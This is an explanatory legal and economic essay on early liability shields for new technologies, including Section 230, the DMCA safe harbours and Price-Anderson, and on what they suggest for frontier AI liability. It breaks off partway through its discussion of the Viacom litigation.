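# Early liability shields for new technologies: Section 230, the DMCA, the EU e-commerce directive, Price-Anderson, and the choice now facing frontier AI

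## What is a liability shield, and what would it mean for one to lock in an industry?

A liability shield is any rule that removes, limits or shifts the damages a class of firms would owe under ordinary law. Legislatures have several times enacted one for an industry whose future was still uncertain. The US Congress did so for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, and for online services in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 added a shield for online services against copyright claims. The European Union adopted its e-commerce directive in 2000, which shields services that carry or store other people's material. Versions of all four still apply. Lawmakers now have to decide whether to give similar protection to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

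The older laws offer some evidence of what happens when a legislature settles liability early. They may have stayed in force after the reasons for them were gone, and they may have changed which companies and designs came to dominate. Judging either possibility requires some idea of what would have happened under ordinary liability.

### What ordinary liability does

Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), it compensates the injured, deters harmful conduct and can punish wrongdoers. Most US tort law is state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed its basic rules.

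Under negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that courts recognise. Strict liability does not require carelessness, so a company that sells a defective product can owe damages however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to products partly because they think a business can usually bear or insure the loss more easily than its customer can. Shavell (2005) notes in the economic survey *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

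Shavell's basic model shows why either strict liability or negligence can lead a firm to take proper care. A firm spends *x* on precautions, and an accident that does harm *h* happens with probability *p(x)*. The best level of care minimizes the total expected cost, *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the firm pays that whole cost, so it chooses the best level. Under negligence the court sets that level as the standard, and the firm pays for accidents only if it falls short, so meeting the standard is its cheapest choice.

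Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has reason to do too much of the risky activity. Strict liability corrects this by making the firm pay for those accidents too. It also requires less of courts, which need to measure only the harm, whereas under negligence they must work out how much care was worth taking.

Suppose a plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cause $100 million of harm, and a safety system costing $500,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. The system would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, twice what it costs, so it is worth buying, and a court would probably find a firm negligent for going without it. A firm with ample assets would buy it under either rule. Now suppose the same plant is run by firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause, so they can lose only what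 they own.

| Firm's assets | Rule | Expected yearly cost without the system | Expected yearly cost with it | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | Strict liability | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| $100 million or more | Negligence | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| $30 million | Strict liability | $0.6 million | $0.8 million | No |
| $30 million | Negligence | $0.6 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
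| $20 million | Strict liability | $0.4 million | $0.7 million | No |
| $20 million | Negligence | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | No |

The smaller firms are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the damages they may cause, so the threat of damages does not fully deter them. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which gives the example of a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety. The problem is milder under negligence, because taking proper care eliminates the liability, while under strict liability it only makes the liability less likely. In the table, a firm stops buying the safety system once its assets fall below $50 million under strict liability, but only below $25 million under negligence. That ranking depends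 on how care is modeled. Shavell treats care as effort rather than money, and a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money.

Insurance could cover harm that a judgment-proof firm can't pay for, but the firm has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on others. If a legislature makes insurance compulsory, the firm has to count the full expected harm when it decides whether to operate at all. Whether it also operates carefully depends on what the insurer can check. The insurer will adjust the premium for a safety device it can verify, but not for operator training it can't assess. In the second case, a fully insured firm may take less care than one with its own assets at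 risk.

Very large firms can be judgment-proof too, if the possible harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines an AI developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The comprehensive regime has by far the lowest total cost to society. But under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion in assets, so the basic regime is the cheapest for it. Counting both safety spending and the expected loss of assets, the basic regime costs the developer $60 million, the advanced regime $75 million, and the comprehensive regime $205 million.

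Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give this developer a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger regimes. On these figures, that seems right for the advanced regime if courts would accept it as reasonable care, since $50 million is less than $60 million. It seems wrong for the comprehensive regime. Even with no precautions, the developer expects to lose only $100 million (2% of its $5 billion). If it cares only about money, it won't spend $200 million to avoid that loss under any rule that works through damages alone.

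A statutory cap on damages limits how much a rich firm can lose, just as a lack of assets does for a poor one. With a $30 million cap, the firm in the top rows of the table would be in the same position as the one in the middle rows.

### The kinds of shield

An immunity bars a claim outright, whatever the defendant knew or did. A safe harbour bars it only while the firm meets stated conditions. A liability cap allows the claim but limits the total payable for one event. An indemnity is a promise by someone else, often the state, to pay damages that the firm owes. Channelling makes one party, such as the operator of a plant, bear the cost of all claims, so that its suppliers do not pay. Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. Since tort law is mostly state law, a federal shield nearly always needs some pre-emption.

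Legislatures combine these approaches freely. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) lists more than a dozen American examples, many of them responses to an emergency rather than to a new industry. During the swine flu outbreak of 1976, Congress barred suits against vaccine makers and let injured people claim from the United States instead. The government could in some circumstances recover the money from the maker. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the liability of airlines and aircraft manufacturers and set up a fund for the victims.

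Courts have come to read Section 230 (U.S. Code, *Title 47—Telecommunications*) as giving services immunity for material that someone else provided, and it also pre-empts inconsistent state law. The DMCA's Section 512 (U.S. Code, *Title 17—Copyrights*) is a safe harbour, which a service that hosts users' material keeps by removing infringing items once it learns of them, among other conditions. The EU's e-commerce directive is also a safe harbour. It reaches well beyond copyright, but it protects intermediaries (services that carry, store or find material supplied by others) only for carrying and storing. Price-Anderson combines a cap, an indemnity and channelling to the reactor's owner with retrospective premiums, which are insurance payments that each owner of a large reactor owes only after an accident, even one at somebody else's plant.

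Whether a law counts as a liability shield depends on the ordinary law it is compared with. Negligence law, which holds firms liable only for harm they cause carelessly, is itself a shield compared with a rule that holds them liable for all the harm they cause. According to the textbook chapter *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, some scholars think negligence law developed partly to protect businesses from the stricter liability they might otherwise have faced. For the four laws, the relevant baseline is the rules that courts would have applied to the same firms if the legislature had not acted.

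### Why shield a young industry, and why not

Supporters of early shields usually start from legal uncertainty, since nobody knows which duties courts will impose on a new technology. Even a careful firm then faces legal costs, pressure to settle and the risk of a mistaken verdict, so it may keep a useful product off the market. Insurance is also hard to find, because insurers set prices from past losses and a new industry has few. Ramakrishnan argues that the possible misuses of general-purpose AI models are so varied that a developer can neither foresee them all nor easily insure against them.

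The third argument concerns benefits that the firm cannot capture. A chatbot that improves doctors' diagnoses helps patients who never pay its developer. If the developer must pay for every harm but collects only part of the benefit, it may withdraw something that does more good than harm. Vaccines are the usual precedent. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who concluded in 2015 that shielding manufacturers had revitalised the vaccine market. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the 1986 American statute that shielded makers of childhood vaccines also created a no-fault compensation programme, to which injured people must apply before they can bring certain suits.

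One answer to this argument dates from the English case of *Powell v. Fall* (1880), in which the court held that if the profit from a dangerous machine will not cover the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Some economists and lawyers add that a government that values the wider benefits can fund them directly, with grants or tax credits, without changing liability rules. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not change particular decisions. A well-subsidised developer that is strictly liable for misuse still has a strong reason to make its model refuse a request for code that somebody might abuse, even when the person asking is probably harmless.

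This is a good reply, but it supports only a choice of negligence over strict liability, which protects developers less than a shield would. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should owe nothing for foreseeable misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". Anyone who wants to exempt a young industry from negligence liability as well needs a further argument, presumably from uncertainty or the lack of insurance.

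The first objection to a liability shield is that it shifts losses from the firm to others. If the plant in the example lacks the safety system, a $30 million cap cuts the firm's expected damages from $2 million a year to $600,000. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $1.4 million, which appears in no budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that critics call the law a subsidy that distorts energy markets. The law's supporters answer that it gives victims an assured source of payment, perhaps a faster one than ordinary lawsuits would.

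Both can be right, because whether a shield leaves victims unpaid depends on what the legislature puts in place of the lawsuit, and the four laws differ a good deal on this. Price-Anderson requires billions of dollars of cover. Section 230 has no compensation fund, so a person whose claim it bars can turn only to whoever posted the material.

The other main objection is that shields lead companies to take less care, and the table shows how. A shield can also deprive the public of information. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs' investigations have probably helped to expose dangerous products and prompt regulators to act, but also that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from testing for risks, because the results become evidence against them. A legislature could in principle use a shield to obtain that information. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes immunity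 in exchange for outside audits and disclosure as the "carrot" among policies for harms by AI agents.

### Two kinds of lock-in

The worry about granting a liability shield early is that, if it proves to be a mistake, it can't be undone once the industry has matured. "Lock-in" covers two versions of this worry. Legal lock-in means that a rule survives because it has become hard to change, whether or not it is still the best rule. Structural lock-in means that the rule has shaped which firms, designs or business models dominate, and that these would not quickly change if the rule were repealed.

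Either can occur without the other. A statute might be politically impossible to change even though the industry it covers looks the same as it would have without the statute. Or a legislature might repeal a shield with little trouble, but the companies that grew up under it might by then be rich enough to bear the liability and keep their position.

People usually cite a rule's long survival, but that doesn't establish either kind of lock-in. A rule can last because it still works well, because nobody with power has wanted to attack it, or because courts would reach much the same results without it. Legal lock-in becomes plausible when the rule has survived repeal proposals from people who had a realistic chance of passing them. Even then, it matters why the proposals failed. The rule is locked in if legislators wanted something better but gave up because too many firms and contracts had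 come to depend on the old rule, whereas its survival is ordinary politics if most of them still thought it was a good one.

A liability shield's survival is stronger evidence of political support when the legislature has to vote to renew it. Section 230 has no sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so it stays in force if Congress does nothing. Price-Anderson's authority to cover new reactors does expire, and Congress has repeatedly voted to extend it. Those votes show continuing support, though that support may itself come from an industry that the law helped to build. Section 230 can still be changed without a renewal deadline, and Congress amended it in 1998 and again in 2018, when it allowed certain claims over sex trafficking.

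Showing structural lock-in instead requires a credible account of how the industry would have developed without the shield, and that account must actually differ from what happened. Growth after enactment is not enough. Congress wrote in Section 230's 1996 findings that internet services had already "flourished" with a minimum of regulation, so it is hard to credit the statute with all the growth that followed. Statements from those who benefit are also weak evidence. The Congressional Research Service reports that the nuclear industry regards liability limits as a prerequisite for any new American reactor, but the industry would have reason to say so whether or not it was true.

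Better comparisons come from cases where the shield does not apply. Another country may have had the same technology under different rules, or the shield may cover only some claims against a company, as Section 230 does by excluding intellectual property. Thresholds also help. Price-Anderson charges retrospective premiums only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so a cluster of designs just below that line would suggest that the rule had influenced engineers. Structural lock-in also requires that the effect persist after repeal. The closest available test is to see whether firms that lost protection in a partial repeal changed what they did.

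## How did Section 230 become a broad immunity?

Section 230 grew out of two defamation suits against early online services. Under defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a false statement it prints as if it had made the statement itself. A distributor, such as a bookshop or newsstand, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statement. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial court decided that CompuServe was like a newsstand because it had no editorial control over Rumorville, a newsletter that a third party had uploaded to the service.

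Prodigy, a competitor, did try to control what its users wrote. It used software to screen messages, and its "Board Leaders" deleted those that broke its guidelines. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for libel over messages on its boards, and in May 1995 a New York trial court held that these controls made Prodigy a publisher. Prodigy objected that it could not read every message before it appeared, but the court emphasised that the company's "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control had exposed it to greater liability.

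So a service that left its message boards alone was liable only for what it knew about, while one that tried to moderate them risked liability for everything it missed. *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* came from a state trial court and bound no other court. Appeals courts might well have rejected it, but Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had an amendment before the House ten weeks after the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). Cox called the ruling "backward" and wanted to protect "computer Good Samaritans" who screen out offensive material. He also said the amendment would establish a policy against federal regulation of online content.

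The amendment passed as part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Other parts of that Act imposed liability for sending obscene or harassing material online, and the Supreme Court struck down two of them a year later. In their report on the final bill, House and Senate negotiators wrote that one of Section 230's specific purposes was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*.

### The text

The protection lies in two provisions. Under subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", so long as it acts voluntarily and in good faith. That condition makes (c)(2) something like a safe harbour, whereas (c)(1) has no condition about what the service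 knew or how it behaved.

Courts have applied (c)(1) both to content a service leaves up and to content it takes down, according to the Congressional Research Service, although a natural reading is that (c)(1) covers only the first and (c)(2) covers the second. Because (c)(1) has no good-faith requirement, a company that removes a post in bad faith may still win.

An "interactive computer service" is any system that gives multiple users access to a server, and courts have applied the term to search engines, social networks, online shops, broadband companies and even employers. An "information content provider" is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can be both, and (c)(1) does not protect it from liability for material it helped develop.

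Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims. A 1998 amendment mainly required services to tell customers about parental controls.

### Zeran v. America Online

The text of Section 230 doesn't settle whether a service is liable when it knows that a post is defamatory and leaves it up. That question reached the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, within two years of the law's passage.

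On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an ad on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The ad told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained to AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but more appeared in the following days. By April 30 Zeran was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the messages, refusing to post retractions and failing to screen out new ones.

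Zeran's lawyers argued for a narrower reading of the statute. They said that because Congress had written "publisher" but not "distributor", it had abolished only the strict rule applied to Prodigy. The rule for newsstands would survive, and AOL would be liable for what it left up after Zeran's calls. Every service, whether or not it moderated, would have been under a rule close to the one in *Cubby*.

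Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), writing for a unanimous panel. He read (c)(1) as barring any suit that puts a service in a publisher's role, including suits over "traditional editorial functions" such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content. He reasoned that a distributor is a kind of publisher, because defamation requires publication and a person who fails to remove another's statement can count as having published it. The law holds distributors liable only if they know of the defamatory statement, but they are still publishers. A service that receives a complaint also remains a publisher, and if anything is more clearly in that role, since it must now decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post.

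Wilkinson also argued that liability after notice would defeat the purposes of the statute. With each complaint, a service would face a possible lawsuit and would have to investigate and make a legal judgment quickly. It could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, so the safe response would be to delete it, and people could silence speech they disliked just by complaining. A service that screened its own boards would also learn of more bad material and so face more liability. This last point is the strongest, because the newsstand rule would have revived part of the problem that Congress set out to fix.

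The linguistic argument is weaker than it looks, because *Stratton Oakmont*, the decision Congress was answering, used "publisher" in contrast to "distributor", even though general defamation law does use the word in the wide sense. The argument from consequences was a prediction that the court had no evidence to test, because AOL had won on the written pleadings before any fact-finding. The DMCA would soon make hosts act on copyright notices, which provides some evidence of how services behave under such a rule.

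The court noted that whoever posts a defamatory message remains liable for it, but this was little help to Zeran because nobody had identified the poster. Zeran also argued that Section 230 should not apply to posts that appeared before it existed. The court applied it anyway because he had sued after Congress enacted it.

### How later courts extended the rule

Every federal appeals court that has considered the question has followed *Zeran* in barring distributor liability. Courts also adopted its phrase about editorial functions, which had the larger effect because it is not limited to defamation. If the test is whether a claim challenges a decision about other people's content, it can apply to almost any kind of lawsuit.

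| Year | Case | What Section 230 barred |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | *Universal Communication Systems v. Lycos* | Claims under state securities and cyberstalking laws |
| 2008 | *Chicago Lawyers' Committee v. Craigslist* | A federal claim over discriminatory housing advertisements |
| 2008 | *Doe v. MySpace* | A claim that the site negligently lacked measures to keep sexual predators from contacting minors |
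| 2016 | *Doe v. Backpage* | Claims under federal and state sex trafficking statutes |
| 2018 | *Hassell v. Bird* | An order that Yelp remove reviews after the reviewer had lost a defamation suit by default |
| 2019 | *Force v. Facebook* | Claims by victims of terrorist attacks that users had allegedly encouraged and coordinated on the site |

The defence can also end a case early. A study of federal decisions up to September 2009 by the legal scholar David Ardia, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that courts had almost always ruled on Section 230 before trial. For a company facing many suits, avoiding the cost of a trial may be worth as much as avoiding the damages.

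### Where they stopped

Courts have found limits in two parts of (c)(1). A claim can fall outside it if the service helped to develop the content or if the claim doesn't treat the service as a publisher.

The leading case on the first limit is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site matched people looking for shared housing and required each new user to state preferences about a roommate's gender, sexual orientation and children. Housing agencies argued that publishing these answers broke federal fair housing law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the questionnaire, because the company had written it. The court also denied protection for the resulting profiles, because the company had partly developed the illegal content by forcing users to answer. Section 230 did protect the site's "Additional Comments"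 box, where users could write what they liked.

The court's test was whether a site "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. Other courts have adopted versions of this test, mostly cautious ones. The Sixth Circuit held that encouraging unlawful posts is not enough. In 2023, a California appeals court went further in a case against Facebook, holding that tools requiring advertisers to choose a target age range and gender could contribute materially to discriminatory advertising. Arguments over whether Section 230 covers text that an AI model writes also start from this test.

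The Ninth Circuit applied the second limit in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The plaintiffs said Snapchat's "speed filter" encouraged users to drive at reckless speeds. The court allowed the claim because it treated Snap as the maker of a defective product, and because Snap could have made the product safer without altering anything its users posted. The court had reasoned similarly in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), where a site allegedly knew from outside sources that rapists were using it to find victims. The site could have warned its users without removing any content.

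This approach is hard to reconcile with *Doe v. MySpace*. The plaintiff there also complained about design, but the Fifth Circuit called that merely another way of blaming the site for its users' messages. One difference is that the harm in *MySpace* came through what users wrote to each other, while the danger in *Lemmon* came from a feature the company had built. Many designs, including age checks and limits on who can message a child, fall between the two cases, and the outcome may depend on which court hears the case.

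The Fourth Circuit has since narrowed its own reading of the immunity somewhat. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), it held that a claim treats a service as a publisher only if the claim depends on the content being improper, as defamation does. It therefore allowed a suit to proceed against a website accused of breaking credit-reporting rules. Several other courts have declined to follow *Henderson* because their own precedents are broader.

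### FOSTA

Congress has narrowed the immunity directly once, in the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law on April 11, 2018. The law permits certain civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking that Section 230 would otherwise have blocked, but keeps the protection for good-faith removal of content. It also created a federal crime of running an online service with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years in aggravated cases, which include reckless disregard of sex trafficking. People injured by these aggravated offences can sue for damages.

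Congress required its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review restitution and damages for the new crime FOSTA created. According to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), prosecutors had charged the crime in one case by March 2021 and had not sought restitution. One person had sued for damages, and a court had dismissed the suit. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was new and that older criminal statutes had worked well. Those statutes had always been available because Section 230 never limited federal criminal law. The authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for buying and selling commercial sex, five days before FOSTA took effect.

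The online market still changed a great deal. GAO found that many operators moved their sites overseas and that buyers and sellers scattered across other platforms, which made it harder for police to collect evidence. It attributes this to both the seizure and the new law, which came so close together that there is no good way to separate their effects. The law review article *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021) likewise concludes that the law's wider effects far exceeded its use in court, and that few people had sued platforms for sex trafficking even though the immunity was gone. Concern that sex workers had lost websites they used to screen clients led to a 2024 bill for an official study of the harm.

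FOSTA is weak evidence of what a general repeal of Section 230 would do. It covered a small, mostly illegal trade and added a serious criminal penalty, so operators had to fear prosecution as well as damages. But it suggests that counting lawsuits is a poor way to measure the effect of changing a liability shield, since companies may leave a market before anyone sues them.

### Recommendations and product design

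Unlike a 1995 bulletin board, most large platforms now choose what each user sees. The plaintiffs in *Force v. Facebook* argued that recommending terrorist content was Facebook's own conduct. The Second Circuit disagreed, reasoning that deciding where to display content is an ordinary editorial decision and that Facebook's algorithms treated all content alike. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on this point.

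The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but did not answer it. In the companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it held that the platforms were not liable under the Anti-Terrorism Act, whether or not Section 230 protected them. The claims in *Gonzalez* failed for much the same reason, so the justices set aside the lower court's judgment without interpreting Section 230. *Taamneh* shows that removing an immunity doesn't create liability, because a plaintiff must still prove an ordinary legal wrong.

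Until 2024, every federal appeals court that had considered algorithmic recommendations sided with the platforms. The Third Circuit disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a suit by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it. The Supreme Court had recently described platforms' selection of posts as their own protected expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, it can't also be information provided by someone else. On that view, much of what a social media feed does falls outside Section 230.

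Other plaintiffs have followed *Lemmon*, arguing that social media products are defective because of how they hold young users' attention, whatever the posts contain. By 2026, some of these suits had ended in verdicts against the companies. But whether Section 230 allows such claims is a question of law for the appeals courts. If they hold that it does, the immunity could shrink considerably without any action by Congress.

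### The sunset bills

Members of Congress have proposed many amendments to Section 230 since FOSTA. *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues, 2025) lists bills that would remove the immunity for child sexual abuse material and for false information about how to vote. It also lists an amendment to a 2025 fentanyl law that would have repealed Section 230, but the Senate did not adopt it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent. This is a separate federal duty, and the Act does not change the text of Section 230.

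Two bills from December 2025 would end Section 230. Under the House bill, the *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), the section would have no effect after December 31, 2026. Its sponsor, Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, argued in *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) that Congress should have included an expiry date in 1996 because nobody could have foreseen social media then. The Senate bill, the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), would repeal the section two years after enactment. Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced it with eight colleagues from both parties.

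Several sponsors see the deadline mainly as a way to force a negotiation. In Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), Senator Richard Blumenthal says companies can agree to sensible reforms now or lose their immunity for good. But the sponsors want different reforms. Durbin wants platforms to do more to protect children, while Senator Marsha Blackburn objects that they censor conservatives. Hageman would shield them from liability for removing material only if it is unlawful. That change to (c)(2) might achieve little by itself, because courts also use (c)(1) to dismiss complaints about removal.

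The Senate bill had not reached a committee vote when the Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230 in March 2026. Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, opposed repeal, arguing that platforms afraid of lawsuits would censor more. Senator Brian Schatz complained that companies treat the section as though it were part of the Constitution. Most of the senators criticised the immunity but did not support repeal. In November, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that senators hoped to pass online safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

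### Did the breadth come from Congress or from the courts?

Critics say judges created most of the immunity. The heading of subsection (c) refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening, and the negotiators' report describes protection for services that restrict access to objectionable material. A service that learns of a defamatory post and does nothing is hardly acting as a Good Samaritan. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, an essay critical of the decision, argues that the law was written to encourage screening, and that the Fourth Circuit went beyond the statute and its history when it found a broad aim of promoting free speech.

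Several judges share some of these doubts. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that Section 230 might leave distributor liability in place, partly because Congress imposed that kind of liability elsewhere in the same Act. Katzmann wrote in *Force* that the immunity now extends to activities "undreamt of in 1996". And if (c)(1) already protects decisions to remove material, it is hard to see why Congress wrote a separate provision for removal, (c)(2), and made it depend on good faith.

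Defenders can answer much of this from the text. Congress put a good-faith condition in (c)(2) but no condition in (c)(1), though it could easily have added one about knowledge. It listed the areas of law it wanted to exempt, and defamation is not among them. The critics also overstate their point about free speech, because Congress praised the internet in its findings as a forum for "a true diversity of political discourse" and called in the policy section for a market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". A rule that encouraged services to delete anything that drew a complaint would fit badly with those aims.

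Congress has also had plenty of time to object to the broad reading. Holmes (2023) points out in *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* that the case law has developed on a text mostly unchanged since 1996. By 2018 the broad reading was settled law, and Congress responded with an exception for a single subject, declaring that Section 230 "was never intended" to protect sites that unlawfully promote prostitution. Congress was objecting to how courts had applied the section, but only on that subject, and it left (c)(1) as it was.

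The critics seem to be right that *Zeran* read Section 230 more broadly than was necessary to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. A narrower reading was available and would have protected Prodigy. But the broad reading was also reasonable, and the text supports it more than the critics allow. The case for blaming the courts is stronger for later decisions that applied a rule about publishers to claims about missing safety features and terrorist attacks. Even without Section 230, courts would probably not have held services liable for every post they had never seen, because the rule that a distributor must know about unlawful material before it is liable derives from the First Amendment.

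## What did the DMCA safe harbours turn into?

Section 230 excludes intellectual property, so Congress had to address copyright claims against online services separately. In 1998 it enacted Section 512 of the DMCA, which roughly follows the rule Kenneth Zeran had wanted for defamation. A host that receives a complaint must act on it or risk liability. The Fourth Circuit had just rejected that rule in *Zeran*, predicting that services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Nearly three decades of practice under Section 512 show how accurate that prediction was.

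### The bargain of 1998

Copyright law was in some ways a greater danger to early online services than defamation law. A person who copies a protected work infringes even without knowing that it is protected, and computers copy everything they carry. The owner can also collect damages without proving any loss. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

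An early test involved Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister who posted the Church's writings to an online discussion group. Erlich used a small bulletin board that reached the internet through Netcom, a large access provider, and the owner of the writings sued all three. Judge Ronald Whyte held in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc* (1995) that Netcom had not itself infringed, because its system automatically copied whatever users sent. But Netcom could be liable for contributing to Erlich's infringement if, after the owner complained, it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing. Whyte left that question for a trial, but Netcom settled before one took place.

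*Netcom* left providers unsure how convincing a complaint had to be before ignoring it could make them liable. Copyright owners wanted Congress to treat online services as publishers. The services replied that nobody could check millions of posts as an editor checks a magazine (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, 2016). Under the compromise, services would owe no damages for their users' infringement if they helped owners to remove it. Senator John Ashcroft secured a late addition that let users object to a removal.

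### From notice to counter-notice

Section 512, in the copyright title of the U.S. Code, protects four functions on different conditions.

| Function | Typical service | Main conditions | Must it remove material on notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Broadband company | It does not choose the material or the recipients, or alter the content | No |
| Caching (temporary copies) | Network operator | It copies automatically and respects the original site's rules on updates and access | Only if the original site has removed the material or a court has ordered it to |
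| Hosting | Video site | It lacks knowledge of the infringement and does not profit directly from infringement it can control | Yes |
| Linking | Search engine | The same as for hosting | Yes |

All four safe harbours also require a service to have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", a phrase Congress did not define. None requires a service to monitor its users or look for infringement, unless an agreed technical standard calls for it.

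Under the knowledge condition, a host must act quickly if it actually knows that material is infringing, or if it is aware of facts that make infringement apparent. Lawyers call such facts "red flags".

The copyright owner usually starts the process by sending a written notice to an agent the host has registered to receive such notices. The notice must identify the work and the offending copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender declares under penalty of perjury only that they act for the owner of a right, not that the copy infringes it. If the notice omits required information, it generally doesn't count as evidence of what the host knew.

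The host then removes the material and tells the user, who can send a counter-notice. To send one, the user must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake and agree to answer a lawsuit in federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the claimant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant has sued by then. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim that material is infringing, or that it was removed by mistake, owes damages to those injured by the claim.

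The DMCA gives hosts more reason to remove material than to restore it. A host that ignores a valid notice loses the safe harbour and may face statutory damages. If it ignores a counter-notice, it stays protected against the copyright owner and loses only its protection against a claim by the user, which is rarely worth much because most hosts' terms of service let them remove what they like.

### One disputed video

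In October 2026 the musician Samantha Shokin found that YouTube had removed her recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain. Gault (2026) reports in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* that the recording had been claimed by Media Nov Records, a company that runs 500 YouTube channels and advertises automated takedowns. YouTube also gave Shokin's channel a strike, which it uses to keep count of repeat infringers.

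Shokin sent two counter-notices. A valid one should have started a statutory deadline for Media Nov to go to federal court or see the video return. YouTube refused both, telling Shokin that it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason and that she should contact the copyright holder, by which it meant Media Nov. Media Nov did not reply to her.

An email from a reporter finally worked. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of hearing from Gault's outlet, 404 Media, and YouTube restored the video about a day later. The copyright lawyer Alfred Steiner told 404 Media that many platforms put a video back when the uploader asserts a right to it, because the law protects them if they do. YouTube says on its help page that it may reject counter-notices it finds incomplete, so the user's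 remedy depends on the judgement of a company with little to lose by refusing.

### Viacom and Veoh

The DMCA doesn't specify how much a host can know about infringement in general before it loses protection. Viacom, the owner of MTV and Paramount, sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material, and Viacom argued that this general awareness was enough for YouTube to lose protection.

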